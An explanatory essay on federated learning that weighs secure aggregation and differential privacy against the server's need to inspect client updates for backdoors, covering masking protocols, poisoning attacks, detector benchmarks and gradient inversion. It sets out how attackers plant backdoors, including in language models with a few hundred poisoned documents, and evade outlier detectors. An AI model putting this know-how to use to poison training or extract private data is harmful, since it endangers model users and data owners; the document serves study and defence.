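# Private training and backdoor defences: whether model updates should be hidden from the server

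## How federated training works and how updates are hidden

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, called a *client*, may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, where the natural training data for a keyboard's word predictions is everything people type, including passwords.

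Model updates contain less than the raw data, but they can still reveal parts of it, so cryptographers have built ways to hide each client's update from the server. However, a hostile client can plant unwanted behaviour in the shared model. Most methods of catching such a client begin by inspecting the update it sent, so the server cannot run these methods in the ordinary way when updates are hidden.

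*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *cross-device* training, which runs across phones and similar devices, from *cross-silo* training, which runs among institutions. A cross-silo group typically has between 2 and 100 members, which are nearly always online. A cross-device population has between a million and ten billion devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and 5% or more of those fail or drop out before the round ends. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, so the server has no track record to judge it by.

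### One round of training

Training consists of rounds, between 500 and 10,000 of them for a typical phone application. Each has five steps:

1. **Selection.** The server draws a sample of clients that are fit to take part. A phone usually has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. **Broadcast.** The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. **Local training.** Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means gradient descent: many small adjustments of the model's parameters, each in the direction that reduces its error on a few examples.
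4. **Aggregation.** Each client subtracts the model it downloaded from the model it now has. The difference is its *update*, a vector with one number for every parameter. The server collects the updates and adds them up.
5. **New model.** The server moves the shared model by the average update.

As a formula, with m clients in the round and Δ₁ to Δₘ for their updates:

new model = old model + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

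The server's learning rate η sets how far the model moves. At η = 1, the new model is the average of the clients' models. McMahan and colleagues use a weighted average, in which a phone with 200 training examples counts twice as much as one with 100, but the unweighted average is enough to follow the argument.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can give a usable model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average did better on the full training set than either model when both had started from the same random parameters, but did badly when they had started from different ones. In a federated round, all clients start from the same broadcast model, so they can train for a while before reporting to the server. This cut the number of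 rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the standard method of one gradient step per round.

The formula uses only the sum of the updates, so the server does not need to know which client sent what, and cryptography can hide the individual updates. If a model has a single parameter and three clients send updates of 4, −1 and 10, then with η = 1 the parameter rises by 13/3, or about 4.3. Without the third client it would have risen by 1.5. Nothing in plain averaging prevents that client from sending 1,000 instead. The usual remedies are *robust aggregation*, which replaces the mean with a rule that drops or limits outliers, and a *norm bound*, an upper limit on the length of each update vector. Both are easy to apply when the server can see the individual updates.

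### Backdoors and plain sabotage

An attacker who controls a client can corrupt training by altering the data the client trains on (*data poisoning*) or the update it sends (*model poisoning*). The attacker's goal matters more than which method they use.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. One test case in *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. If the backdoor succeeds, the classifier works about as well as before on everything else, including other cars. Someone who tests it on an ordinary collection of photographs will therefore see a good score and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

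An *untargeted* attack makes the model's accuracy fall or stop rising. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the server will eventually notice this because it can watch the accuracy. To study backdoors, they need to measure both accuracy on the main task and the attack's success rate on the inputs the attacker chose. They can measure both because they planted the backdoor themselves. An operator running a real system can measure only main-task accuracy, unless they guess which inputs to try.

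### The two distrusted parties

A federated system may have to guard against both hostile clients and whoever controls the server, whether that is the company that runs it, an employee with administrator access or an intruder.

Security proofs distinguish two versions of this second threat. An *honest-but-curious* server follows the protocol exactly, but whoever controls it may keep and study every message it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding attacker as someone who can store and analyse what the server receives but cannot put new code on it. A *malicious* server may depart from the protocol in any way, for example by inventing clients or misreporting which clients are still connected. Some designs that fully protect updates from an honest-but-curious server give no protection against a malicious one, so a claim that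 "the server cannot see the updates" means little unless it specifies which kind of server it assumes.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. It is a form of *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the protocol that later work uses as a baseline.

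Every pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold 4, −1 and 10. A and B have agreed on the number 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 5. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the agreed number to its own value, and the other subtracts it.

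| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 7 (with B), + (−3) (with C) | 8 |
| B | −1 | − 7 (with A), + 5 (with C) | −3 |
| C | 10 | − (−3) (with A), − 5 (with B) | 8 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The server receives 8, −3 and 8, and recovers the correct sum of 13. C holds the outlier, but its message is identical to A's. If the server dropped the message that looks odd, it would drop B's, even though B's update was unremarkable. The sum would also be wrong, because B's masks would no longer cancel. *SAFELearning* (2021), which proposes a way to detect backdoors despite the masks, states that masking therefore lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters.

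The small whole numbers in this example make it easy to check but insecure. Anyone who knew that masks ran only from −10 to 10 could infer something about the update from a message of 25. Real protocols prevent this with modular arithmetic, in which all values lie between 0 and R − 1 and counting past R − 1 starts again at 0, as on a clock face. With R = 100, B's −3 becomes 97, and the server computes 8 + 97 + 8 = 113, which wraps round to 13. The masks are random over the whole range, so every message is equally likely whatever update it hides. Bonawitz and colleagues state in a lemma that the messages look like uniformly random numbers whose only connection with the updates is that they have the same sum.

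An update has thousands or millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. Sending whole masks between all pairs of clients would overload a phone's connection. So each pair uses the Diffie–Hellman method to derive a short shared secret from public messages, and both partners expand it with the same pseudorandom generator into a mask as long as the model. Parameters are decimal fractions, which modular arithmetic can't handle directly, so clients round them to whole numbers first. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DISAGG* that the loss from rounding is negligible if the range has at least 2³² values.

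### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection. Suppose B agrees on masks with A and C, then disconnects before sending anything. The server holds 8 from A and 8 from C, which add up to 16, but the true sum for A and C is 14. The extra 2 is left over from the masks agreed with B, because A added 7 and C subtracted 5.

The server could ask A and C for those two numbers, but if A dropped out before answering, the same problem would arise with A's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues instead use *secret sharing*, a technique invented by Adi Shamir. Before any client sends a masked update, each client splits the key used to generate its masks into shares and distributes them among the others. Any t shares are enough to restore the key, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it. For t = 2, the client draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives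 each participant a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains the protocol using the same example of three clients and two required shares. When B drops out, A and C send the server their shares of B's key, and the server recomputes the 7 and the 5 and obtains the sum, 14.

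This repair creates a new weakness. Suppose B was only slow, and its message of −3 arrives after the server has rebuilt B's masks. The server can then remove the masks and read B's update, which is −3 + 7 − 5 = −1. A malicious server could do this deliberately by claiming that B had dropped out. To prevent this, every client adds a second, private mask to its message and distributes shares of that mask too. The server may request shares of a client's pairwise key if the client dropped out, or shares of its private mask if the client reported. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same participant, so the server can never remove both masks.

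This still doesn't fully protect against a malicious server, which could tell half the clients that B is still connected and the other half that B has dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share. The stronger version of the protocol adds a round in which the clients sign the list of those still connected and check one another's signatures. It also needs an independent registry of the clients' identities. Without one, the server could simulate every phone but one and collect all the shares of the real phone's secrets.

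The threshold t determines how much collusion the protocol tolerates. It must exceed half the number of clients if the server acts alone, and two thirds if the server may collude with just under a third of them. In the second case, the sum the server learns still combines values from at least a third of all clients.

All these theorems concern privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues say that they do not guarantee a *correct* sum when some clients are hostile, and that the protocol does not check whether inputs are reasonable. The server would see a grossly malformed total and could repeat the round with other clients, but Bonawitz and colleagues concede that a client reporting, say, double its real values would be hard to detect.

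The remedy they mention is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a hidden value satisfies some condition and reveals nothing else about the value. C might have to prove that the number under its mask lies between −5 and 5. If the number were 10, C could not prove this, and the server would reject the message without learning the number. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that a single such proof would take more resources than their entire protocol. Lycklama and colleagues have since built a system that attaches such proofs to masked updates.

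Masking places a fairly small burden on clients. With about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit numbers per update, Bonawitz and colleagues put the traffic at 1.73 times that of sending the updates unmasked. The server has more work to do, because a client that drops out leaves uncancelled masks in every remaining client's message, and the server must remove them. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, a single-threaded server needed 2 seconds of computation when nobody dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did.

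Later protocols aim to reduce this overhead. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, the source of the protocol known as SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only a few neighbours. Mehmood and colleagues drop the masks and use a small committee of clients to add the updates. Each client splits its update into shares, each committee member sums the shares it receives, and the server combines these sums into the total. For 100,000 clients with 100,000 parameters, they estimate a speed-up of 4.6 times over the best previous protocol, though only against an honest-but-curious server. In both protocols the server still receives only a sum, so it still cannot inspect individual updates.

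### Other ways of hiding an update

Masking has three main alternatives, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to ask who can still see a single client's update.

| Method | What the server receives | Who can still read one update |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Random-looking numbers with the right sum | Nobody, unless enough parties collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted numbers that it can add without opening them | Whoever holds the decryption key |
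| Noise added by the client | The update itself, blurred | The server, in the blurred version only |
| Trusted hardware | Encrypted numbers that only an isolated part of the machine can open | The program running in that part |

*Homomorphic encryption* allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. A server with encryptions of 4, −1 and 10 can combine them into an encryption of 13 without learning any of the four numbers. The key that decrypts the total also decrypts the individual numbers, so the server must not hold it. An outside party could, but Avent and colleagues note that a federated system does not normally have a trusted outsider. The remaining option is to split the key among the clients, so that only a quorum can decrypt anything. Some schemes allow only addition or only multiplication. *Fully* homomorphic schemes can evaluate any function, in principle including a test for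 suspicious updates, but they require much more computation.

A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that runs code its operator can neither inspect nor alter. It can also prove to a remote party which code it is running, a process called *attestation*. A client checks the proof, encrypts its update so that only this code can read it, and sends it. Inside the isolated area, the program works with the unencrypted numbers 4, −1 and 10, and it could discard the 10 if programmed to do so. Unlike masking, trusted hardware hides the update from people but lets a program read it.

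The client must then trust both the chip and the program. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program protects privacy. To check that, outsiders need published source code that they can compile and compare with the attested program. Timing or patterns of memory access can also reveal the data, and Avent and colleagues consider these *side channels* hard to rule out completely. They recommend that clients send updates rather than raw examples, even to trusted hardware, so that less data leaks if the hardware fails.

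Hiding an update with noise requires no trusted party. The client adds random numbers to its update before sending it, and nobody can subtract them. The noise makes the model less accurate, and estimating by how much requires a definition of how much noise is enough.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee, which a system obtains by limiting each contribution and adding noise, that one person's data barely changes the output. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and for any set S of possible outputs,

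Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Under differential privacy, any output would have been nearly as likely if any one person had not taken part. The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 a person's presence can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, at ε = 1 about 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times. The number δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit. Because the limit grows exponentially with ε, two systems that both use differential privacy may offer very different guarantees. Daly and colleagues, for example, report budgets from 0.994 to 13.69 for the language models in Google's keyboard. These are worst-case bounds, and an attacker may learn much less in practice.

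In federated learning, hiding updates with noise usually starts with a norm bound. The system scales any update that exceeds the bound down to it, so that no client can change the sum by more than a known amount, and then adds noise in proportion to the bound. Without the bound, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because a sufficiently large update would still be detectable.

The definition leaves open what counts as "one person's data". *Record-level* privacy protects a single training example, while *client-level* privacy protects everything one client contributed. If someone has typed 500 messages on a phone, a guarantee of ε = 1 per message adds up to only ε = 500 for the person, which is no meaningful protection, so phones call for client-level privacy. If the client is a hospital, each record may be one patient, so record-level privacy can protect the people who need it. Client-level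 privacy would instead hide whether the whole hospital took part, and with only five hospitals, the noise needed for that would probably make the model useless.

The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. Suppose hiding one client's contribution to the sum requires noise with standard deviation σ. Under *central* differential privacy, the server adds this noise once, and the clients have to trust it to do so. Under *local* differential privacy, each client adds this much noise to its own update, because each update has to be private on its own. If the clients' noise is independent, the noise in the sum of n updates has standard deviation σ√n, which for 10,000 clients is 100 times what the central approach requires.

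Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each of n clients adds noise with standard deviation σ/√n. That is too little to protect its own update, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, in which the noise reaches σ. In theory, this is as accurate as adding noise centrally, without needing a trusted server. Daly and colleagues say that in practice it still lags behind central methods, because the best of those either depend on carefully randomised selection of devices or carry information over from round to round, and both are hard to distribute across thousands of phones. In one Google model that used the distributed method, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee.

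### Hiding the update and protecting the model

Secure aggregation and differential privacy address different privacy concerns, but discussions of "private" federated learning often conflate them. Avent and colleagues distinguish how a system computes a result, and who sees the intermediate steps, from what the result itself reveals. Daly and colleagues call the corresponding aims data minimisation and data anonymisation.

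A system can mask updates without adding noise, or add noise without masking them. If the masking works perfectly but nobody adds noise, the server sees only sums of updates, but those sums go into the model, which may be sent to hundreds of millions of phones. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a keyboard, where the server may learn that somebody in the group typed a certain word without learning who. This is harmless for a common word, but a home address identifies the person. Masking the individual updates doesn't prevent this, because the information is still in the sum.

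Now suppose a second system lets the server's operator see every update, but adds enough noise to the sum that users of the released model learn almost nothing about any single client. The operator can inspect and filter the updates in any way before adding the noise, provided the privacy calculation accounts for the filtering. The first system hides updates from the server, so its operator cannot inspect them, even though its model may leak more. A privacy requirement therefore rules out inspecting updates only if the people whose data is at stake need protection from the server, and not just from those who later use the model.

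## The case for letting the server inspect updates

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, wrote that secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from detecting anomalies" in what clients submit. That remark is the core of an argument for letting the server read individual updates, which has four premises:

1. In a system that almost anyone can join, some clients will be malicious, and a few are enough to plant a backdoor.
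2. Testing the model's accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, so a server that wants to catch one has to look at individual updates.
3. Hiding the updates takes this evidence away, together with the means of finding out who sent a malicious one.
4. No substitute for inspection protects the model well enough.

If all four premises hold, an operator who wants to keep backdoors out should let the server see every update. Few writers defend all four, though. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued for the first three, but they also called secure aggregation essential for privacy and did not propose giving it up. *SAFELearning*, *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) and *PRoVeFL* (2026) all repeat that hiding updates hinders detection, but each proposes a design meant to provide both privacy and detection. They therefore accept the third premise but reject the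 fourth.

### How few clients an attacker needs

When millions of devices take part in training, nobody can make sure that all of them are honest. A phone's security can't guarantee this, because malware may control the training software. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore assume that some clients are malicious and ask how many an attacker needs.

In their word-prediction experiment, each of roughly 80,000 Reddit users represented one client, and the attacker wanted the model to finish a certain sentence with a chosen word. They report that an attacker who controlled 8 clients, including the updates those clients sent, reached 50% backdoor accuracy, while one who could only poison training data needed 400 clients to reach the same accuracy. The figure of 400 is uncertain, because their results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000. With either figure, an attacker gains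 far more from controlling updates than from controlling data.

The server drew 100 clients per round, so one of the 8 compromised clients among 80,000 would be selected in about one round in a hundred. That was enough for the attack to work, because one malicious client could raise the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% in a single round, and the accuracy then declined gradually.

These results come from small networks, and the closest recent evidence on large ones comes from ordinary central training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents could not. For the largest model, 250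 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and the result can't be converted into a number of malicious federated clients. But it is evidence against the assumption that a fixed amount of poison becomes harmless when mixed with enough honest data.

The number of attackers still matters. Across 875 federated runs in *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that adding malicious clients raised the backdoor's success rate in every comparison, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. A few malicious clients are not always enough. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker 10% of all clients and let the server average the updates without any defence. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 0.2% to 100%, depending on the attack and the dataset.

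The premise is about open systems, and it fits phones better than ten hospitals bound by a contract. To attack the hospitals' system, someone would have to break into one of them or recruit an insider. But a compromised hospital would supply a tenth of every average, a far larger share than any phone supplies.

### Why testing accuracy is not enough

A backdoored model can pass an ordinary accuracy test, as in the earlier example of the green cars. Large networks have room for several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten at once, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations of language models can also miss backdoors.

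The server could instead scan the finished model for hidden behaviour, but individual updates give it a natural basis for comparison that scanning lacks. All clients in a round start from the same model and train it for the same purpose. If one client has also taught the model to label green cars as birds, its update must include parameter changes that serve that goal. The server can look for the update that differs from the others without guessing the attacker's goal.

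### What inspection looks for

Suppose a model has only two parameters and five clients send the updates in this table. The *cosine similarity* in the last column compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Client | Update | Length | Distance to the nearest other update | Cosine similarity with C |
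|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| C | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| D | (9, 12) | 15.0 | 9.4 | 0.99 |
| E | (4, −3) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.14 |

A check on length flags only D, while a check on direction flags only E, because D is longer than the majority but points the same way. A check on distance flags both. *Clustering* sorts the updates into groups whose members lie close together. Here A, B and C form one group, and D and E are left over. The server keeps the largest group, on the assumption that most clients are honest.

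Real updates have millions of entries, but many detectors combine the same ingredients:

- *Multi-Krum* adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and averages only the updates with the lowest totals.
- *FLAME* clusters updates by direction and discards those outside the main cluster. It then shortens long updates to the median length and adds noise.
- *DeepSight* analyses each client's model more closely before clustering.
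- *FLDetector* predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates don't fit the prediction.
- *BackdoorIndicator* has the server add a task of its own to the model before sending it out, and checks how that task has fared in each model that comes back.

Robust aggregation can use the same information without labelling any client an attacker. The median of the five first entries is 4, and so is the median of the five second entries, so a server that takes medians would move the model by (4, 4), and D and E would have little effect on the result. The server still needs the five separate updates to compute these medians.

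### What masking takes away

Under secure aggregation, the server would receive only the sum of those five updates, (24, 20). The average, (4.8, 4.0), looks much like C's ordinary update. The server could not tell from it that one client's update was three times as large as the others, or that another's pointed in a different direction.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues qualify the word "provably" themselves. They write that detection is impossible unless the protocol builds it into the aggregation, and that doing so securely and efficiently was then a difficult open problem. The proof therefore applies to a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Later authors tend to be more cautious. *CQSA* (2026) says that secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect bad behaviour, and *PRoVeFL* says that it makes malicious updates harder to identify. In *Robust Federated Learning for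 Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu say that stronger privacy often reduces what a filter can observe.

Nguyen and Thai trace the conflict to the assumptions of two separate lines of research, each of which relies on a party the other distrusts. Work on privacy usually treats both the server and the clients as honest-but-curious, which rules out malicious updates. Work on poisoning treats the clients as malicious and the server as honest, so it allows the server to read everything.

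It is hard to measure how much a full view of the updates helps a defence, but *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) comes close. It compares the same attack and defences with and without a central server, on a model that recognises physical activities from smartphone sensors. With a server that saw every update, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a third filter called SPP held the backdoor's success rate to about 16–21%. Without a server, clients exchanged models directly and each saw only its neighbours' models. All three filters did worse, and against SPP the backdoor succeeded almost every time. The limited view probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because each client's own model also gradually absorbed the backdoor, which made malicious updates look normal. Nor does the comparison include a masked system, in which nobody sees any individual update.

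**Tracing.** Suppose an operator learns from a complaint that its keyboard finishes a certain sentence with an advertisement. If the server has kept the individual updates, the operator can test each one to see which produce the behaviour. If it has kept only sums, the operator may find the round in which the behaviour appeared, but can't tell which of that round's hundred clients was responsible. Finding several rounds that contributed to the behaviour would narrow the list, and Bhaskar and colleagues mention a method that does this systematically by testing clients in groups.

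Tracing is most useful among institutions. A hospital takes part in many rounds, and its partners know its identity and can expel it or hold it accountable. Phones seldom return for a second round, so excluding them comes too late to do much good, and FLDetector would have no history on which to base its predictions.

**Removing past contributions.** Once the operator has identified a malicious client, it may want to undo that client's contributions. If the server had kept all three updates from the earlier example (4, −1 and 10), it could recompute the average without the 10. With only the total of 13, it could restore the model from before the round, but it would also lose the two honest contributions.

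Even with complete records, subtracting the attacker's updates only approximately repairs the model. In every later round, honest clients started from a model that already contained the malicious change, so their updates partly depend on it. To remove the change entirely, the operator would have to repeat the training from the round that introduced it, with clients that may no longer be available. Detection benchmarks do not measure how close the approximation is.

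The loss matters less for the many backdoors that fade as honest clients keep training, but some last too long for waiting to be a remedy. Dao and colleagues kept training for 300 rounds after their attacks had stopped. In an image classifier trained by plain averaging, the two most successful backdoors still worked more than half the time for nearly all of those rounds.

Tracing and removal require the operator to keep every client's updates for months or years, not just inspect each one briefly before averaging. This makes them the part of the argument that conflicts most with privacy.

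### How well inspection works

Federated learning is meant to learn from people whose data differ, so their honest updates differ too. This is a problem for inspection, which depends on honest updates resembling one another and malicious ones looking different. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that honest updates vary so widely that anomaly detection would be ineffective even for a server with full access to them.

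The benchmark by Dao and colleagues tests this fairly directly. The server is trustworthy and sees every update, but has no clean data to check them against. A tenth of the clients are malicious and carry out five different attacks. The two tasks are classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10, with 10 clients per round) and recognising handwritten characters (FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round and a different writer's samples on each client). The table gives the range over the five attacks. RFLBAT is another detector that groups updates.

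| Detector | Malicious updates caught, photographs | Malicious updates caught, handwriting | Honest updates flagged when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 7–36% | 1–79% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 1–17% | 31–94% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 35–38% | 1–32% | 7.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 82–85% | 0–37% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 67–100% | 24–43% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20% | 21% | 5% |

Some of the better-looking results depend heavily on the test set-up. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers in each round, which no real operator would know. In rounds without attackers that number was zero, so Multi-Krum removed no updates and raised no false alarms. BackdoorIndicator caught nearly every malicious update in most of the photograph tests, but it seems to have flagged nearly every other update too.

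FLAME did worse on the photographs than random selection would have. With these numbers of clients, about 15% of the updates in a round that contains an attacker are malicious, so about 15% of the updates discarded at random would be malicious. Between 3% and 12% of the updates that FLAME discarded were malicious. A filter like that removes honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones, which increases the attacker's share of the average. This may explain why the simplest of the five backdoors succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% of the time with plain averaging.

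Good detection can make a backdoor much less successful. With its extra information, Multi-Krum cut the success rate of the simplest backdoor on the photographs from 58.2% to 12.2%. Against the strongest attack, it caught 82% of the malicious updates, but the rest were enough to make the backdoor work every time.

Multi-Krum was the best detector on photographs and one of the worst on handwriting, and DeepSight was close to the reverse. In the sensor experiment by Bouchiha and colleagues, FLAME kept the backdoor to about a fifth. An operator could accept such uneven results if it knew which detector suited its own system, but it cannot find out by testing detectors on live clients because it does not know which clients are malicious or what their backdoors do.

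Differences between clients' data account for some of this unevenness. Bouchiha and colleagues varied these differences in their tests without a central server. Against Multi-Krum, the success rate of one attack on a traffic-sign recognition model rose from 6% with similar data to 77% with dissimilar data. Methods that rely on similarity between clients suffered most in these tests. *FedBAP* (2025) also reports that most of the defences it compared with its own got significantly worse as the data diverged.

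Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a more general explanation. They define the deviation δ of a backdoor as the expected distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. An outlier detector catches a backdoor when δ is large, but when δ is small enough, the malicious update falls within the normal spread, and a detector strict enough to stop it would also stop honest updates. In their experiments, 13 existing defences failed with at most 4 malicious clients out of 20, and some failed with only one. They deliberately assumed an extreme attacker that knew the defence in full and saw every honest update before sending its own.

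If the server has a little clean data, it can train the combined model further on that data, which tends to erase weakly planted backdoors (small δ) but not strongly planted ones. Inspection has the opposite weakness, so Fenaux and colleagues combined the two. Their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, including those by the all-knowing attacker. In the main experiments, the server had 2,000 clean examples, fewer than an average client held.

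This is the best recent evidence for inspection, though it supports a weaker premise than the original one. Inspection can force the attacker to stay close to the honest updates, where another defence has a chance of removing the backdoor. It is not enough to catch backdoors by itself, and several detectors do very little on their own. Combining inspection with another defence also requires clean data on the server, which Dao and colleagues ruled out in their benchmark because they consider it contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

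### Honest clients with unusual data

In the example with five clients, E's update pointed away from the others. E may be an attacker, the phone of someone who writes in a dialect, or a hospital with many patients who have a rare disease. The numbers are the same in each case. Discarding E protects the model if E is an attacker, but otherwise it keeps the model from ever learning from the people it serves worst.

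Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected in 2018 that federated learning exists to make use of varied and unusual data, so by design the server should accept even updates that diverge a lot from the current model. In their test without an attacker, a word-prediction model reached 16.2% accuracy when the server combined updates by taking medians, compared with 19.3% when it averaged them.

In the newer benchmark, Dao and colleagues found similar losses of accuracy when they trained models with various aggregation rules and no attackers. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, a trimmed mean 70.8% and the median 54.1%. A rule called *robust learning rate*, which adjusts or reverses the server's step on parameters where clients disagree about the direction, weakened the two most sophisticated attacks more than any other rule did, but it also reduced accuracy to 27.9%, too low for the model to be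 useful.

Filters that discard whole updates seem to reduce average accuracy less, but that average is a poor measure of the harm they can do. FLAME flagged 39.3% of honest updates in rounds without an attack, and the model still reached 72.6% accuracy. If a filter shuts out the 2% of clients who write in a dialect, and the model gets half of their words wrong, overall accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. An accuracy test misses the exclusion of a small group for much the same reason that it misses a backdoor: both affect only a few inputs.

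Supporters of inspection can reply that the server need not exclude a flagged client. It can give the client's update less weight, as Bhaskar and colleagues do, and restore the full weight when the client's behaviour looks normal again. This helps a client that had one odd round, but someone whose data are always unusual would count for less in every round. Human review does not easily solve this problem either, because a reviewer sees millions of parameter changes and not the sentences or scans behind them. To tell whether E is an attacker or a dialect speaker, the reviewer would need to look at E's data, which federated learning was supposed to keep private.

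The objection is weaker when there are few clients and they know one another. Ten hospitals, for example, can agree in advance on what an unusual update might mean and call the hospital that sent it.

### What a substitute has to match

The remaining premise compares inspection with its alternatives: proofs that limit the size of hidden updates, detection on encrypted updates, trusted hardware, and tests of the finished model. All of these have to work about as well as inspection, which, judging by the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, does not perform very well.

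A substitute for inspecting updates may still require too many resources or too much trust. *PRoVeFL* says that designs combining secure aggregation with robustness often need a lot of computation and communication, or relax their trust assumptions. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, stresses that secure aggregation does not prevent poisoning by itself and must be paired with robust aggregation and anomaly detection. This supports adding defences to secure aggregation, but does not establish whether they require the server to see individual updates.

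The theory of Fenaux and colleagues suggests that the server might not need to read updates to get much of the benefit of inspection. They class norm bounds with outlier detection because both work against large deviations. A client can prove that its update respects a norm bound without revealing the update, so if a bound could replace the detector in their combined defence, the updates could stay hidden. But their three undefeated combinations are built on FLAME, Krum and a detector called Multi-Metrics, all of which need to read the updates.

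## The case for hiding updates from the server

Letting the server inspect updates means letting whoever controls the server read them. The argument for hiding updates makes four claims about what that could lead to:

1. Updates reveal the data that clients trained on.
2. An operator's promise not to look does not protect clients against a breach, a dishonest employee, a court order or a later change of policy.
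3. Nobody can undo a disclosure, whereas an operator can roll back or retrain a poisoned model.
4. People and institutions take part because the system guarantees their privacy.

Experiments strongly support the claim that updates leak information about the training data. The claims about reversibility and people's reasons for taking part have weaker support. The argument also relies on an unlisted assumption, that hiding individual updates keeps the data private.

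### How an update gives data away

*Gradient inversion* means reconstructing training data from an update. A client's update is made up of *gradients*, which are sets of parameter adjustments computed from training examples.

An update can reveal the data a client trained on, even in a very small model. Suppose the model predicts a number from an input x as w × x + b, and a client trains it for one step on a single example. With the usual squared-error measure, the adjustment to b is proportional to the model's error, and the adjustment to w is proportional to the error times x. If x is 3 and the prediction is too high by 2, the adjustments to w and b are in the ratio 6 to 2, so anyone who sees them can divide the first by the second to recover the 3.

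This no longer works when the batch contains a second example. If that example's input is 5 and its prediction is too low by 1, it contributes −5 and −1. The totals are then 1 and 1, and their ratio of 1 matches neither input.

Real networks are too complicated for a single division, so attackers usually search for the data instead. They have the shared model and can calculate the update that any made-up data would produce. The problem is to find made-up data whose update matches the real one. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, describe it as a minimisation, which in simplified notation is:

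choose X to minimise distance(u(X), u) + α × r(X)

Here u is the observed update, u(X) is the update that the candidate data X would produce, and r(X) is a penalty for implausible data, such as an image that looks like static. The number α is the weight given to the penalty.

A good match often means that X is close to the real data, because a large model's update contains far more numbers than the data does. A language model with 160 million parameters produces an update of 160 million numbers, while a batch of 128 sentences with 16 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) has only 2,048 unknowns. Many of the numbers in the update are redundant, but enough are informative to narrow the search.

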